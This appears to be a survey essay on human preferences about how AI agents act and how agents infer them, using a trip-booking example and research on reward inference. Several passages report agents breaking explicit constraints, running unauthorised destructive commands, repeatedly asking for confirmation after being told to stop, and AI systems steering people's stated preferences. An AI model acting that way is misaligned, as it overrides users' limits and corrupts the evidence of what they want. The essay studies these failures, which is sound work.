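# Kinds of human preferences about how AI agents behave, and how agents infer them

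## What it means to have a preference about how an agent acts

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on a person's behalf, for example by editing files, sending messages or buying things. Most agents today combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software that carries out the steps the model chooses. People who give work to an agent want a result, but they usually also have preferences about how the agent gets it, such as which files it should leave alone, what it can decide without them, and how often it should interrupt them.

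Suppose Ines, who works in Lisbon, types to her agent: "Book my trip to the client meeting in Munich on the 14th." The agent can read her calendar and email, search travel sites and pay with the company card. Her instruction gives a city, a date and a purpose, but it is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open things she cares about. She also has the following six wishes, one of each kind that an agent may have to work out.

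| Kind of preference | What it is about | Ines's wish |
|---|---|---|
| Result preference | What the finished work should be | A direct flight that lands the evening before, and a hotel within walking distance of the client |
| Limit preference | What the agent must not do, touch or change while working | Leave the meetings already in the calendar where they are |
| Process preference | A reusable standard for how work should be carried out | Compare fares with bag and seat fees included, on this trip and every other |
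| Authority preference | Which decisions the agent takes alone and which it refers to her | Hold a hotel room without asking, but bring her any purchase she cannot cancel |
| Communication preference | What the agent tells or asks her during the work, when, and in how much detail | One short message with all the open questions, and nothing after eight in the evening |
| Information preference | What the agent may observe, keep, use and share | Read the calendar for free dates, skip the medical appointments, and give her passport number to the airline only |

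Only the result preference is about the booking itself. The others are about how the agent acts while making it, and the finished booking would show little or nothing about whether the agent followed them.

### The same booking by two routes

The agent could carry out this task in two ways. In run A, it checks the calendar for free dates, compares full fares, holds a room, and sends Ines one message asking whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket. She agrees, and it buys the ticket. In run B, it moves one of her calls to make room for an earlier flight, moves the call back, reads her medical appointments, buys the non-refundable ticket without asking, and sends nine messages, two of them near midnight. Ines prefers run A, as most people would, even though both runs end with the same flight, the same hotel and the same charge on the card.

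The whole sequence of states and actions in one piece of work is a trajectory. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of agents that adapt to individual users, write it as

$$\tau = (s_0, h_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, a_{T-1}, s_T)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the outside world at step $t$ (the calendar, the travel site, what the user has typed), $h_t$ is the agent's own working state and $a_t$ is the action it takes. A reward function $R$ gives each trajectory a number, and researchers use it to represent how much a person prefers that trajectory: she prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ when $R(\tau) > R(\tau')$. A preference in the everyday sense, such as "no messages after eight", is then a pattern in the ranking. Of two trajectories alike in every other way, the one without the late message comes out higher.

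If the reward depends only on the end state, then $R(\tau) = g(s_T)$ for some function $g$. Runs A and B finish in the same state, so they get the same reward whatever $g$ is. A reward of this form therefore can't represent Ines's ranking, but one that takes the whole trajectory as input can.

The two runs do end in different states if the final state is described in enough detail, because after run B Ines has lost some sleep and the agent has details of her health that it did not have before. A sufficiently detailed description would therefore capture the path the agent took. This helps little in practice, because somebody has to decide what the description includes, and they usually choose a narrow one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the complete record of a run from its outcome, the final state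 of the environment. For an agent that books flights, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, which does not include Ines's lost sleep.

The reply also covers only part of what people want. Some wishes about conduct are wishes about its later consequences. Ines, for example, guards her passport number because she fears fraud. Other wishes concern the act of choosing. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that preferences may be sensitive to the process by which a choice comes about, including who makes it. Ines may want to pick the ticket herself even if she would pick the one the agent was about to buy. When an agent applies a preference to a new case, it should drop a wish that serves some further purpose if that purpose no longer applies. A wish to be the one who decides doesn't depend on a further purpose, so it doesn't lapse in this way.

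An agent can reach a good end state by a path somebody would object to. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs counted as successes by τ-bench, a well-known test in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Across three models, between 27% and 78% of the successes contained a violation along the way, such as misstating the company's policy to the customer or acting against it. Scoring by end state therefore misses many violations. However, a language model did most of the judging, and many of the rules were the company's rather than the customer's, so the range is weak evidence of how many customers would have minded.

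Better evidence that people mind how an agent acts comes from programmers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against a coding agent during real work. In 38% of them the agent had broken an explicit constraint, and in 18% it had written faulty code. The broken constraints include cases where agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, or ran destructive commands nobody had authorised. Some of the constraints concerned the code itself, such as a demand to keep a change minimal, so not all of the 38% were complaints about conduct.

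People will not all want the same conduct. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 models carry out everyday tasks. When a user wanted to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices. A parent who wants tailored advice may welcome the question more than a parent in a hurry would. The study profiled agents and did not survey parents, so this is a guess, though a plausible one.

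### How earlier work sorts preferences

Researchers had several ways of sorting what people want from AI before agents were in common use, and each sorts by something different.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the best-known list, which distinguishes six possible goals for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want or ought to want. Suppose Ines had typed "book the cheapest flight".

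- An agent aligned with her *instructions* does what she tells it, and books a 5 a.m. departure with two changes.
- An agent aligned with her *intentions* does what she meant, presumably the cheapest flight a sane person would take.
- One aligned with her *revealed preferences* goes by her behaviour, and picks the airline she flew on her last nine trips.
- One aligned with her *informed preferences or desires* does what she would want if she were rational and well informed. She might drop that airline on learning that her loyalty points have expired.
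- One aligned with her *interest* does what is objectively best for her, which may be whichever flight lets her sleep.
- One aligned with *values* does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. It might suggest the train.

Each entry in the list is a standard an agent could follow, and Gabriel finds something wrong with every one. An agent can take instructions too literally, and intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences fare worst, because people choose things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and adapt to bad circumstances until they want less than they deserve. Informed preferences avoid some of these errors, but nobody can observe them directly, and a well-informed person can still want to do harm. Interests leave out what people owe to others (theft can be in a person's interest). Gabriel settles on values,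 but grants that this leaves open which values and who chooses them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus on the narrower point that revealed preferences are not enough.

Most of this is unnecessary for a wish like "no messages after eight", since the wish harms nobody. The worry about adaptation still applies, though. Someone who has only used clumsy agents may insist on approving every step because she has learned to expect mistakes. An agent that treats this habit as her settled view will keep asking for approval long after the reason for it is gone.

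In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) adopted Gabriel's list for a review of more than 400 papers and observed that researchers often use its terms interchangeably. When Tang and colleagues applied the list to their coding sessions, they kept only instructions and intentions, reasoning that chat logs cannot reliably show the other four. Their decision is sensible, and it shows a limit of the list as a tool for studying agents. Researchers can use the list to decide whose judgement should ultimately count, but they cannot reliably identify most of its entries from the records that agents produce.

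A second scheme, with roots in the neuroscience of reward, sorts preferences by the psychological process that produces them. Liking is the pleasure a person feels, wanting is the pull that makes her act, and approving is what she endorses on reflection. These can conflict, as when Ines enjoys business class and clicks on it out of habit but thinks that her firm should not pay for it. Facial expressions are a rough signal of liking, choices of wanting, and statements of approving. An agent that watches only Ines's clicks will conclude that she prefers business class and miss her disapproval.

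Goyal, Chang and Terry (2024), in *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment*, started from interviews. They simulated more than thirty negotiations over a used Nikon camera, picked out six ways in which the agents went wrong, and showed ten people a transcript of each. The participants thought aloud about what the seller's agent should have done. From their comments Goyal and colleagues drew six dimensions on which a person and an agent need to agree:

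- what the agent must know about the item and the sale ("knowledge schema")
- where it may act alone ("autonomy and agency")
- which negotiating strategy it follows, and whether it has the skill to do so ("operational alignment and training")
- how its behaviour reflects on the seller ("reputational heuristics")
- ethics, including whether to disclose that it is a bot
- when and how it contacts the seller ("human engagement")

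This scheme sorts by topic of concern and comes closest to the six kinds in the table. Autonomy corresponds to authority preferences, and human engagement to communication preferences. Other dimensions fit less neatly. Much of the knowledge schema is plain fact, such as whether the camera has scratches, and reputation overlaps with all the kinds, since a rude tone, a slow reply and a broken promise can all damage it. The participants also disagreed. When the agent sold slightly below the agreed minimum, one called it unacceptable, while another was satisfied because a negotiation is malleable. The participants were ten employees of a technology company in the United States who looked only at failures, so their answers can't show how common either view is, but their disagreement does show that a single default will not suit everyone.

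Xu and colleagues classify preferences along two axes. The first is how the preference is expressed. A user states an explicit preference directly, while the agent has to infer an implicit one from behaviour or context. The second is what they call semantic function, which separates behavioural preferences from topical ones. Behavioural preferences cover tone, reasoning style and general habits of interaction, and are often stable across tasks. Topical preferences cover interests, opinions, and likes or dislikes for particular things, and vary more with context. The scheme's main strength is that it allows all four combinations. The second axis works less well for agents, because its categories suit a system that mainly talks and recommends. "Do not move my meetings" is not about tone or taste, and "ask before you buy anything I cannot cancel" doesn't fit well in either category.

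Research specifically on agents has produced more detailed lists of preferences, each covering one part of the problem. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 31 settings for how a user may like to interact with an agent, such as its pace, its transparency and how often it asks for confirmation. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) sorts privacy preferences by stage of a task: whether an agent may be present at all, what it collects, what it does with the data, whether it stays afterwards, and what it decides alone. In one of the paper's prototypes, an assistant plans a five-day trip to Japan. It produces the same itinerary with or without privacy preferences, but saves the trip to the user's profile and logs the exchange only when there are none.

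### What a preference is about, and how a person expresses it

Several of these schemes do not separate what a preference is about (the flight, the calendar, the timing of messages) from how it becomes known. Gabriel's list puts instructions and revealed preferences alongside interests and values, although the first two are, among other things, evidence about a person, and the last two are standards for judging what to do with that evidence. The list's two entries for preferences cover what a person's behaviour reveals and what she would want if she were rational and well informed. Neither is simply what she says she prefers, whereas ordinary usage also counts such statements as expressing a preference, as when Ines says that she prefers a direct flight.

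A preference can be stated, revealed or latent, depending on whether and how the person expresses it. A stated preference is one she puts into words. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from what she chooses or does. A latent preference shapes her judgement but does not appear in the current instruction. Ines's wish to approve anything she cannot cancel could be any of the three. She might tell the agent about it, or she might have turned down the last four non-refundable fares it proposed. Or she might never have thought about it, and find out that she cares when the charge appears on the card.

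Whether a preference is latent depends on the instruction, so a preference that a user stated in one conversation can be latent in a later one. *ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) gives an example from real dialogues. In April, a user corrected an assistant that had analysed a product by market share, asking it to look at who uses the product and how. Six weeks later, the same user asked about a different product without repeating that standard. The user still held the preference, but the evidence for it was in the earlier conversation. Inferring a preference from such evidence is a separate mathematical problem.

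Two research projects differ on which forms of expression count as evidence of a preference. *MAESTRO* (2026), a method for adapting a conversational agent's screens to its user, stores a preference only when the user expresses it in words, not when the user merely selects an option. In their tests, Li and colleagues instruct a simulated user (a language model playing a person with assigned preferences) never to state its preference and to show it only through the way it talks. Both projects study "user preferences", but an agent built for one could fail completely at the other.

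Preferences also vary in strength. *MAESTRO* marks each preference as hard, based on cues such as "must" or "only", or soft, based on cues such as "ideally", and treats unclear cases as soft. Either a limit preference or a result preference can be hard or soft. Ines must be in Munich before the meeting starts, which is a hard result preference. She would rather the agent left her Friday call alone but would forgive it for moving the call if no other flight existed, which makes this a soft limit preference.

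The six kinds divide preferences by what they are about, mainly because subject matter largely determines whether the evidence is in the finished work, in the log of actions, or only in the person's head. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also divides by subject, separating a task's goal (the intended final state and deliverables) from its constraints (permitted actions, approvals and things to preserve). Across twenty combinations of model and software, making the constraints vague or leaving them out reduced the share of runs that finished the work by only 2.1 percentage points, but reduced the share that respected the constraints by 73 points. The agents could not have known some of those constraints, and an agent facing a latent limit preference is in the same position.

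These six kinds are a working division. Nothing in psychology requires it, and other people could reasonably divide preferences differently. One wish can also fall under two kinds. "Do not open my medical appointments" limits both what the agent touches and what it may observe. Kochar and colleagues count autonomy as a privacy preference because they understand privacy as protecting a person's control over her own affairs, while the table above puts it under authority. If an agent wakes Ines at midnight to ask about a non-refundable ticket, it respects her authority preference by leaving the decision to her but violates her communication preference by messaging her at that hour.

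## How an agent turns human behaviour into evidence

An agent can observe only what people do, such as picking a flight, typing a sentence or cancelling a run, and must infer the preferences that would explain it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general way to do this by treating every piece of behaviour as a choice. The person could have done other things, and she probably did this one because she preferred the outcome. The paper is about robots, but the mathematics works equally well for an agent that books travel.

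### From a choice to a belief

Suppose the agent drafts an itinerary with a cheap connection through Zurich, and Ines replaces the connection with a direct flight. Knowing whether she generally values a direct flight over a low price would help the agent plan her next trip.

The agent needs a list of what the person could have done, which Jeon and colleagues call the choice set and write as $\mathcal{C}$. Here she had two options: leave the connection in the draft or swap it for the direct flight. Sometimes the person sees the whole set, as when an agent shows her two itineraries and asks which she likes. More often the set is implicit, and the agent has to assume what was in it.

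The agent then has to map each option to a trajectory, because a reward function scores trajectories, not clicks or sentences. This mapping is called the grounding, $\psi$. In the example the mapping is easy, because leaving the draft alone leads to the trip with a change in Zurich and swapping leads to the direct one. An instruction such as "nothing too early" fits many trajectories, so $\psi$ returns a probability distribution over them.

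Next comes a model of how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward:

$$P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c)}[R(\tau)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c')}[R(\tau)]\big)}$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c)}[R(\tau)]$ is the average reward of the trajectories that option $c$ leads to, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. When the rationality parameter $\beta$ is 0, the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the best option almost every time. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by imagining somebody who settles for choices that fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann formula has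 the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no other assumptions about her. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

The last step is Bayes' rule, which combines the model of choice with what the agent believed beforehand:

$$P(R \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C})\, P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(c \mid R', \mathcal{C})\, P(R')}$$

Here $P(R)$ is the prior, the agent's belief in the reward function $R$ before the choice, and $P(R \mid c)$ is its belief afterwards.

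Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, and starts with a probability of 0.7 that Ines puts price first and 0.3 that she puts a direct flight first. Under either hypothesis, her preferred option has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Ines would then choose the direct flight with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) \approx 0.88$ if she puts direct flights first, and about 0.12 if she puts price first.

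| | Price first | Direct first |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability of choosing the direct flight | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Product of the two | 0.083 | 0.264 |
| Belief after (product divided by 0.348, the sum of both) | 0.24 | 0.76 |

One swap has raised the agent's belief in "direct first" from 0.30 to about 0.76. There is still roughly a one in four chance that Ines puts price first and chose against her usual ranking this time.

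The answer depends heavily on numbers the agent supplied itself. The same swap would raise the belief to only 0.54 with $\beta = 0.5$, but to 0.99 with $\beta = 3$. An agent that assumes people are more careful than they are will become too sure too quickly.

### Behaviour that fits the recipe

Picking a flight is easy to model as a choice. Jeon and colleagues showed that behaviour which hardly looks like choosing can be modelled the same way, once someone has worked out the options and the grounding. The table lists six of the types of behaviour they cover, with examples from the Munich trip.

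| Behaviour | On the trip | What she chose from | What the choice maps to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Ines picks one of two itineraries on her screen | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | She books a trip herself while the agent watches | Every trajectory she could have carried out | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | She changes a flight in the agent's draft | Every change she could have made | The agent's trajectory, adjusted to fit the change |
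| Switching off | She stops the agent as it is about to move a meeting | Stop it, or do nothing | What the agent had done so far and then no further action, or the whole planned trajectory |
| Language | She types "nothing before nine" | Everything she might have typed | All trajectories that fit the words, each equally likely |
| State of the world | Her calendar has no meetings on Friday afternoons | Every state she could have brought about | All past behaviour that would have led to this state, each equally likely |

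The worked example used the simplest model of a correction, a choice between the old trajectory and the new one. A fuller model would also include as options all the other flights Ines could have substituted.

A person who switches an agent off could have done nothing, so her choice is evidence that she expected the rest of the plan to be worse than no plan. When a person gives an instruction, the alternatives she didn't choose are also evidence. The instruction "Do not go into the water" is consistent with a robot that never moves, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay still. The formula accounts for this because its denominator includes the other things she might have said. The state of the world is evidence too, because people's actions have shaped it. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a carpet with no footprints beside a paved path, from which a robot can infer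 that people avoid the carpet. An agent can infer limits on its own conduct in the same way, before anyone states them.

Different kinds of behaviour give evidence about different things, as a small grid world in the paper shows. A robot has to cross the grid to reach a goal, and there is a rug in the way. The reward function has three weights, for staying off the rug, for keeping it clean and for reaching the goal. Given a path across the rug and a path around it, a person chooses the path around. This rules out every reward function on which walking over the rug is good. It gives no information about the weight on reaching the goal, because both paths end there.

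If the reward is a weighted sum, $R(\tau) = w \cdot \phi(\tau)$, where $\phi(\tau)$ lists the features of a trajectory and $w$ their weights, then a choice between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ depends only on $w \cdot (\phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_2))$. Any feature with the same value in both trajectories cancels out, so the choice gives no evidence about its weight. A demonstration of the same walk does give evidence about the goal, since the person could have walked somewhere else.

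If an agent only asks Ines to choose between finished itineraries, it will learn her preferences about fares and departure times. However often it asks, it will learn nothing about her preferences on midnight messages or her medical appointments, because the itineraries do not differ in those respects. By contrast, Runs A and B from the previous section end in the same booking, so a choice between them is evidence about preferences for the agent's conduct, not for flights.

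All these types of behaviour go into the same formula, so an agent can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, provided the observations are independent once the reward function is fixed. Jeon and colleagues also let a program decide which type to request in simulated grid worlds. It learned most from demonstrations at the start, when it knew little, and comparisons were better later for settling details. They add that a person's choice of how to react is also evidence. If Ines stops the agent when she could have edited its draft, the draft was probably beyond repair.

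### What the wording adds

When somebody asks for "the JetBlue flight", she picks out a flight and also shows which of its features she had in mind. She could have called it "the expensive flight". Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a model that uses both kinds of evidence. It assumes that a speaker chooses an utterance $u$ partly to get the right action now and partly to describe her preferences for later:

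$$P(u \mid R) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid R) + (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid R)$$

The model was tested on a game in which one person, with a secret set of preferences over eight flight features, described the flight she wanted to a partner. The model then predicted her favourite in new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. It was right 52.8% of the time using only the flights she referred to, 57.8% using only her words, and 59.1% using both.

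Most of the useful evidence therefore came from the words, and adding the flights helped a little. The flights became relatively more useful as a game went on, because people kept mentioning the same few important features, while each new flight still gave some evidence about all eight features. Real requests are probably harder to learn from, since the players were acting out preferences that the researchers had assigned, and the test used the games in which the pairs had communicated best.

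### When the agent has the options wrong

The agent raised its belief from 0.30 to 0.76 after Ines's swap, assuming that she could have kept the connection. If the connection had sold out by the time she opened the draft, leaving only the direct flight, anyone would have taken that flight regardless of preference, so the belief should have stayed at 0.30.

The agent can even update in the wrong direction. Suppose the connection had sold out and the site offered two direct flights, at €180 and €400. Ines takes the one for €180. A traveller who puts price first would do that with probability 0.88, while one who cares only about flying direct would do it half the time, since both flights are direct. Her choice should therefore lower the probability of "direct first" to about 0.20. The agent still raises it to 0.76 because it sees only that a direct flight has replaced a cheap connection, so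 it counts her choice of the cheapest available flight as evidence that she doesn't mind paying more.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the errors a robot makes when it is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw a cheaper one will infer that she likes flashy wrapping and high prices.

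They sorted the errors by whether the agent's assumed set of options was too small, too large or partly different, and by whether the best option was open to the person. Then they simulated each class in grid worlds with lava to avoid. The median loss was zero in every class. They also proved that if the person would have made the same choice from either set, and mistakes in both directions are equally likely, the losses and gains cancel on average. The damage was concentrated where each set held options missing from the other and the best option was only in the agent's set, as in the example of the two direct flights. Losses there could be ten times the worst in the neighbouring classes.

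An agent will notice some of these errors. If a person does something the agent thought impossible, it knows that its assumptions are wrong and can act more cautiously. If she makes a choice it expected, it has no sign of the error. Recording which fares were on the screen when Ines chose would help, but it would not show what she overlooked. Similarly, someone who approves a plan without reading it has not chosen its contents over any alternative.

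### Whether language models make the update

Agents built on language models do not usually calculate any of this explicitly. They read the record of what a person has done and produce a next step, which may not resemble the Bayesian answer. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

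In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models to infer preferences over several rounds. In each of the five rounds of their flight task, a model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user wanted. They trained one copy of the model on the user's true choices and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which include reasonable guesses that turned out to be wrong.

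*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared the copies. The copy trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, the copy trained on true answers did so 69% of the time, and the untrained model did so about as often as chance. The first copy's training gives it an advantage on this measure, but the researchers also looked inside the models. When they inserted the internal pattern for a particular preference, such as a liking for short flights, the first copy's recommendations usually changed as Bayes' rule would require, while those of the copy trained on true answers hardly followed the rule.

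Right answers alone may therefore not teach a model to keep track of how unsure it should be. The main tests used a model with nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and in the standard version the simulated user had fixed preferences and never chose badly. These tests show that a language model can learn to make something close to this update, but not how closely today's large agents approximate it without such training.

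### Telling a preference from a mistake

People make systematic mistakes. Suppose Ines always books the evening before she flies and pays more for it. She may be putting the job off and regretting the cost every time, or she may value being able to change her plans until the last moment. The Boltzmann formula assumes that mistakes are random, so an agent using it treats a repeated mistake as a preference. Three swaps like the one in the worked example would raise the agent's probability for "direct first" above 0.99, whatever caused them.

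Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent cannot infer both a person's preferences and her errors from her behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner contains all her good sense and biases, and turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, which specifies what she does in every situation. They then give the agent the whole policy, the best evidence that behaviour could provide. The agent has to find a planner and a reward function such that $p(R) = \pi$.

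Far too many pairs of planner and reward function fit $\pi$, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces $\pi$ anyway. Ines's late bookings could mean that she wants low fares and plans badly, or that she wants high fares and plans excellently. Guessing wrong can also lead to a severe loss. Whatever the agent does, its decision is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some candidate reward function.

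Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider three absurd ones:

- Ines wants nothing, and just happens to act as she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and always succeeds.
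- At every moment she wants to do anything else, and always fails.

A program needs only a few extra instructions to construct each of these three explanations from the policy. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than these. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For instance, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of human bias would have to include that. The claim that a sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, supported by argument but not proved.

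They do prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function in the true explanation leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program hardly any longer. In the Boltzmann formula, the behaviour stays the same because $\beta R$ equals $(-\beta)(-R)$. A traveller who puts price first, with $\beta = 1$, takes the cheap connection 88% of the time, and so does one who puts direct flights first but, with $\beta = -1$, usually picks what she likes less. The worked example avoided this problem only because it assumed a positive $\beta$.

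People often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will let an agent infer people's preferences. *Learning human preferences*, a later blog post on the same problem, suggests assuming, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that a red face and shouting mean anger, and that certain behaviours are biases.

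In *What does an imperfect agent want?*, Armstrong (2016) favoured modelling people's irrationality over two simpler approaches. One assumes that people know what they want and act on it, which they often don't. The other defines a person's preferences as whatever she says they are when asked, which gives an AI system a reason to influence her answers.

Some readers of the blog post thought that the problem might not need a special solution. They argued that what happens when two hockey teams change ends is easier to describe if one assumes that each team wants to score, and that an AI system should find this assumption as useful as people do. The reply was that people make the assumption easily because they already have a theory of mind, and that only experiments can show whether a system without one would arrive at it.

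I think language models make the hopeful answer more plausible than it looked in 2017, because the text they learn from is full of human judgements about what people wanted and who made mistakes.

Ines's colleagues are unlikely to conclude that she enjoys overpaying. It is harder to tell whether she procrastinates or likes to stay flexible, and two of them might disagree. The agent could ask her, but it would still have to assume that she knows the answer and gives it honestly.

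### Whether preferences are the right thing to infer

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose a general assumption about human error called resource rationality. It holds that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, so their mistakes come mostly where a decision is hard to work out. An agent that assumes this will give more weight to a choice Ines thought about for an hour than to one she made in a taxi. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and expected it to be extremely difficult in practice. Resource rationality is the kind of assumption about human error that they ask for, so the disagreement is about how well it would work.

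Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also have a more basic objection, which would hold even if an agent could perfectly separate preferences from mistakes. A preference only ranks one option above another, without giving the reason. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so an agent that learns only the ranking has no basis for extending it to new choices. Ines may have chosen the direct flight because she once missed a connection and dreads missing another, or because she wants to be home sooner. If her next trip offers a slow direct train and a faster route with one change, the first reason favours the direct train and the second favours the faster route.

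They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. Ines first judges each flight separately on cost, comfort and the risk of delay. She then weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, with weights that depend on the situation. Finally, she acts on the resulting ranking. An agent with this model could keep her judgement about delays but change the weights when she travels on holiday instead of for work.

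The second stage can also fail to produce a full ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equally good. A reward function cannot represent this because it gives every option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An agent that relies on a reward function may then steer her towards an option she never preferred.

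Some of their criticism concerns the form of the reward function. Many methods add up a separate reward for each step, and such a sum can't express "send me one message with all the questions" unless the state includes a count of the messages so far. A reward function that takes the whole trajectory as input can express it, but without limits on its form, it can also fit any behaviour. For example, a function that gives a reward of 1 to exactly what Ines did and 0 to everything else fits her behaviour perfectly but doesn't help predict what she wants next.

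Preferences also change, sometimes because of the agent. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction partly creates the preferences it seems to reveal. If an agent aims only to satisfy the preferences people express, that aim does not distinguish serving people from shaping what they want. If an agent always lists direct flights first, its user may come to prefer them, and the agent's records would look as if it had learned a preference she already had.

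Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on, rather than simply satisfy its user's preferences. They say a good assistant admits that it may be wrong about what the user wants and avoids carrying a preference from one setting to another without good reason. It leaves hard choices to the user, pays attention to the values behind the user's requests, and will not harm others on the user's behalf.

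This changes the role of preferences without removing them. The paper accepts that a single reward function is reasonable in narrow settings where people are willing to trade one value off against another, such as travel planning, and that a good assistant still has to learn the preferences of each person it helps. Asking before spending money may be part of any good assistant's role, but the assistant can learn only from Ines the amount below which she would rather not be asked.

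Researchers can also test an agent's grasp of a person's preferences more directly than its grasp of her reasons, because they can check a predicted choice against what she actually does. For a wish as simple as "no messages after eight", her ranking of the options contains nearly everything the agent needs. Her reasons matter much more when the agent moves between settings. Ines's choice of a direct flight to Munich is decent evidence about how she would want to travel to her next client meeting in Vienna, but poor evidence about how she would want her mother's holiday booked.

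## Preferences about the result

Suppose Ines tells an agent, "Book my trip to the client meeting in Munich on the 14th," and it finds thirty itineraries that get her there on time. All thirty do what she asked, but most of them would annoy her. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives a costlier example, in which a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

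*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) calls an action correct if it meets the user's explicit request, and preferred if it also fits the user's unstated preferences. Without more information about the user, an agent chooses arbitrarily among the correct actions.

### Which attributes matter, and how much

To choose well, the agent needs to know which attributes of a trip Ines cares about, what she wants on each, and how much each counts against the others. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, write this as a list of triples $(\theta_j, v_j, w_j)$, where $\theta_j$ is an attribute, $v_j$ is the value the person prefers on it, and $w_j$ is its weight. The weights add up to one. A result $r$ then gets the score

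$$\sum_j w_j\, g_j(r, v_j)$$

where $g_j$ grades the result from 0 to 5 on attribute $j$. They use it to grade explanations, but it works equally well for flights. Suppose Ines would like a direct flight, an evening arrival and a low fare, and the agent has two candidates.

| | Direct, €310 | Via Zurich, €140 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for being direct | 5 | 1 |
| Grade for evening arrival | 5 | 5 |
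| Grade for low fare | 1 | 5 |
| Score with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Score with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Two travellers with these two sets of weights would both ask for a flight that is "direct, in the evening, and not too expensive", but they would want different tickets. People readily mention the attributes they care about, but they rarely say how many euros a direct flight is worth to them.

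Even the list of relevant attributes is uncertain. Three people who marked which attributes mattered in 20 of the scenarios agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The preferred value of an attribute also depends on the situation. In an example from Li and colleagues, a person wants technical terms in a medical explanation when she is studying for an exam, but plain language when she is the patient.

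A weighted sum also lets enough of one thing make up for a lack of another, which is wrong for hard preferences such as arriving before the meeting. *COMPASS* (2025), a travel-planning benchmark, therefore requires agents to meet the budget, occupancy and dates first, and lets them trade off only softer wishes such as a lower price or more amenities. An agent that mistakes a hard constraint for a soft one may book a cheap trip that is useless. If it instead treats a soft wish as a hard constraint, it may report that no suitable trip exists when Ines would happily have given up the hotel gym.

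### From a value to an action

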